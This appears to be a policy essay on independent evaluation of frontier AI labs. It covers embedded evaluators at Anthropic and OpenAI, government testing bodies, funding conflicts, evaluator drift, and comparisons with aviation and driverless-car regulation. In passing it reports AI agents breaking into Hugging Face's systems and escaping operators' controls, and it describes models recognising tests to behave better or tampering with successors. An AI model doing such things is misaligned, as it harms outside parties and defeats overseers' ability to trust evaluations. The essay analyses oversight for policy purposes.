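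| Arrangement | What the developer does or arranges itself | Who pays the outside checker | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Sets thresholds, tests and judges the result | No outside checker | No outside checker |
| UK AI Security Institute | Lends models for testing | British government | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Lends models for testing | US government | No |
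| EU AI Office | Evaluates its own models and documents the results | EU | Not beforehand, but the EU can later restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House accord | Sets up internal controls and finds outside auditors | Left to each company | No |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Chooses the evaluators and sets their access | Varies | No |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through appointed experts, and seek fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover. These powers apply mainly after a model is on the market.

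The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. The White House then kept the document private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the tests are secret, outsiders could not tell whether they had become easier.

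The government also delegates some test design. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI and tried on about 30 models. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which is an advantage over public tests. But Meta, a developer of frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

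Three state measures involve private auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. As with classification societies, the government would have authorised the certifiers and the company would have picked one. AB 1405, also as introduced, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. In Illinois, audits under SB 315 begin in 2028, so nobody will be able to compare successive audits until about 2030.

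In September 2026 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The agreement is voluntary. The administration has not specified how it will monitor the agreement, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a rewritten news story.

### Evaluators inside the companies

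That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged that the company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

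| Evaluator and developer | Size of the work | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
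| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week pilot | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". A critic told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but it welcomes the projects because nobody had forced OpenAI to accept them.

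Under its terms, Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will be able to see if OpenAI grants less access next time. The FAA's trial of alternating weeks at Boeing had no such disclosure.

The evaluators' pay differs as much as their access. METR and Transluce take no fee, though the AI companies supply computing power. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture therefore has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than a ship surveyor does from a quarrel with one shipowner.

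### Time, turnover and familiarity

The shortage of time is the easiest of the three mechanisms to measure. METR's review of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* To give each model a separate review of the same size within eleven weeks, METR would have needed seven or eight people. The comparison is rough, because METR was studying the pace of research and not testing each model.

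METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. At double speed, evaluators who assess models at fixed steps in capability have half as long for each step. Applications to the FAA outgrew its staff over a decade or more, whereas this speedup took about a year.

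Investigators of an AI incident have already delegated work as an overloaded agency would. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they rated the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

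Apollo's project is much larger. If its six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 104 person-weeks, which is what two resident inspectors spend at one nuclear plant in a year. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

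CAISSI has lost leaders and may be losing independence. HeadTopics reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, far less than its British counterpart, and has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments. The director it hired in April lost the job within days, and a replacement resigned after a few months. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If CAISSI's scrutiny falls, leadership and politics will explain it more directly than acclimatization.

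People also move between the laboratories and their evaluators. Elizabeth Kelly, the American centre's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, and the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These moves bring scarce expertise but also create the shared outlook that Kwak described among bankers and their regulators. Departures from the laboratories matter too, because evaluators rely on insiders to tell them what to ask. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face inquiry, apparently for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Thezvi expects the firings to discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

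METR is the evaluator most exposed to familiarity. Its *Featured Research* lists five projects involving Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026, not counting those of the autumn. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that accounting rules on independence would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. But the social ties existed before the first review, so they would weaken METR's checks from the start and would cause a decline only if they grew closer.

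### Driverless cars in California

California's permits for driverless cars provide a longer record of officials repeatedly approving the same AI systems. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has licensed testing with a safety driver since 2014, and testing without one and public deployment since 2018. The Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether a company may carry paying passengers. Both agencies rely heavily on data from the applicant, which certifies that its cars are safe for the proposed conditions.

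Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, passed through the stages quickly. It won permission to test without a driver in 2020, to deploy in 2021, to charge for night rides in part of San Francisco in 2022, and to charge at all hours across the city in August 2023. City officials opposed the last step because driverless cars had got in the way of fire crews. On 2 October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

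The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It found the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, including by not showing officials the video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Like Boeing, Cruise was slow to tell its regulator what mattered most. But the DMV acted much faster than the FAA did after the Lion Air crash, so four approvals in three years had evidently not dulled its response to an accident.

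The approvals of Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, look more like a decline. In August 2023 the commissioners voted in public to let it charge for rides at all hours in San Francisco. When Waymo asked to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, commission staff put the request on hold in February 2024, then approved it by letter on 1 March. In November 2025 the DMV approved a far larger area covering much of the Bay Area and Southern California.

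Waymo had also earned some of this trust. A 2024 study that the company wrote with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than expected from human drivers. That is good evidence about injuries, but the study covered too few miles to show whether Waymo has a lower death rate. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule Waymo would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

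Scrutiny has since increased again, this time from other authorities. Federal officials opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Since July, a state law has let California police issue notices to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Regulators have given lighter approvals to a company with good data and quickly suspended one that hid something, which is roughly what a regulator relying on earned trust ought to do. The sample is small, with two main companies and few serious accidents.

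### Predictions that could fail

The workload explanation predicts that outside evaluators will spend less time on each model as releases multiply. The prediction fails if person-hours per model hold steady or rise. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Until recently outsiders often tested the final version shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), so they could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development. The embedded projects of late 2026 are evidence against the prediction. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, evaluation and internal use over four months. Nobody regularly publishes hours per model, so the trend is uncertain, as it is for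 aircraft certification.

Another expectation is that developers will lean more on earlier results, as manufacturers of medical devices do when they cite a predicate. Some reuse is already visible:

- After updating GPT-5.6 in August 2026, OpenAI applied the same safeguards as for the original version.
- Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concerned Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", so one argument could cover several models.
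- In reviewing Anthropic's 2025 risk report, METR drew partly on measurements it had made for other purposes.

None of this is worrying by itself. OpenAI still ran safety and capability tests on the updated model, and added new tests of how it treats teenagers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further in allowing reuse by letting a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is about as safe as an earlier reference model. The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment itself, a protection that the chain of hip implants lacked. The prediction would be wrong if the share of tests that developers rerun stayed constant over the next several releases.

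A third prediction is that companies will redefine a limit after a model reaches it, much as NASA did with its O-rings. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which first applied to the reasoning models it released in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. That loosened the policy, but OpenAI had not yet classed any model as "High" risk, so it was not moving a limit that it had already reached.

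Anthropic's case is closer and still unresolved. In August, the company wrote in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was worded less confidently, and METR used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed too.

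ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised an account of where the company stands against its policy. If Anthropic declares the threshold crossed and adds the safeguards its policy requires, the prediction fails in this case. If it rewrites the threshold, it may still have a good reason, because METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and a threshold crossed while the risk is low may be badly placed. To tell whether the change reflects learning or drift, outsiders would need Anthropic to specify the evidence for the new threshold before the next model reaches it.

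Finally, if familiarity drives acclimatization, an evaluator should object less the longer it works with one company. METR's published record so far contradicts this. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. By November, METR had raised a more serious objection, questioning whether Anthropic had missed its own warning signal.

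There are two reasons for caution. First, in May METR still accepted that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field of research. That is an argument from a clean record, though METR also had its own test results. Second, by November outsiders could check less of METR's reasoning, so they would have trouble noticing if it ever became less demanding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

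### Reasons AI might be different

Evaluators may get used to reviewing frontier models, even though each one can do things its predecessors could not. The 737 MAX was also partly new, and the FAA still counted the older 737's record towards lighter checks. Evaluators read about each new model in the same kind of documents, often from the same people, and the model may be only a modest update. However, new capabilities may keep them from ever seeing the same thing often enough to get used to it. According to thezvi, METR's staff reported a substantial acceleration at Anthropic although they had not expected one.

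Incidents are also far more frequent than airliner crashes. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Frequent faults should keep checkers alert, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. But checkers could also come to treat faults as routine, as happened with O-ring damage. A weaker response from companies and governments to the next break-in than to the attack on Hugging Face would suggest that this is happening.

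AI is harder to check than an aircraft in at least two respects. First, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which makes a clean result less informative. In the earlier example, a design had a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw. If a review catches half of such flaws, a clean result lowers that chance to about 11 percent. But if a flawed model also behaved well in half of the tests that would have exposed its flaw, the review would catch only a quarter of the flaws, and a clean result would lower the chance to only about 16 percent.

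Apollo Research adds that a model may do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Aviation and drug regulators focus on the point of sale because an unsold product rarely hurts the public. An AI regulator modelled on them could be strict about releases and still miss the period of greatest danger.

### Copying the regulators of other industries

Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency to license powerful models, and others have proposed an equivalent of the FDA. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that year that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few firms and would not stop misuse, because the cost of training capable models keeps falling. Kapoor has pointed out that earlier tests of AI agents checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, and missed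 errors along the way. A licensing agency would need better tests to work well.

Some of the riskiest types of medical device kept using the FDA's lighter 510(k) route for decades. An AI licence would probably also come with a lighter route for updates, and most releases could end up using it. The AI regulator could limit drift by requiring developers to compare each update with the last fully tested model rather than the previous update.

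Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors has drawn different objections. Gyges argues that METR lacks the staff, independence and authority of a regulator, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank supervisor gets its authority from law. Krell points out that bank examiners work in larger teams and rotate. Defenders can answer that no law yet provides such examiners, so the choice for now is between limited access and even less access. Anthropic has said in *An update on independent evaluators* that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its contract with Accenture strains that principle.

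Private certification has more academic support. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Competition would encourage the regulators to find cheaper and better methods, but companies might choose the most agreeable regulator. The Gujarat pollution trial tested a remedy that combined random assignment, central payment and repeat readings. Anthropic has said it prefers pooled funding, which would provide the central payment.

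Aviation also has independent accident investigators, and AI has made a modest start in this area. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that federal agencies issued in the autumn for AI agents that break out of their operators' controls during training or testing. One is to notify the government. The NTSB can demand records from an airline without the airline's consent, whereas the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI by invitation and depended on what OpenAI let them see.
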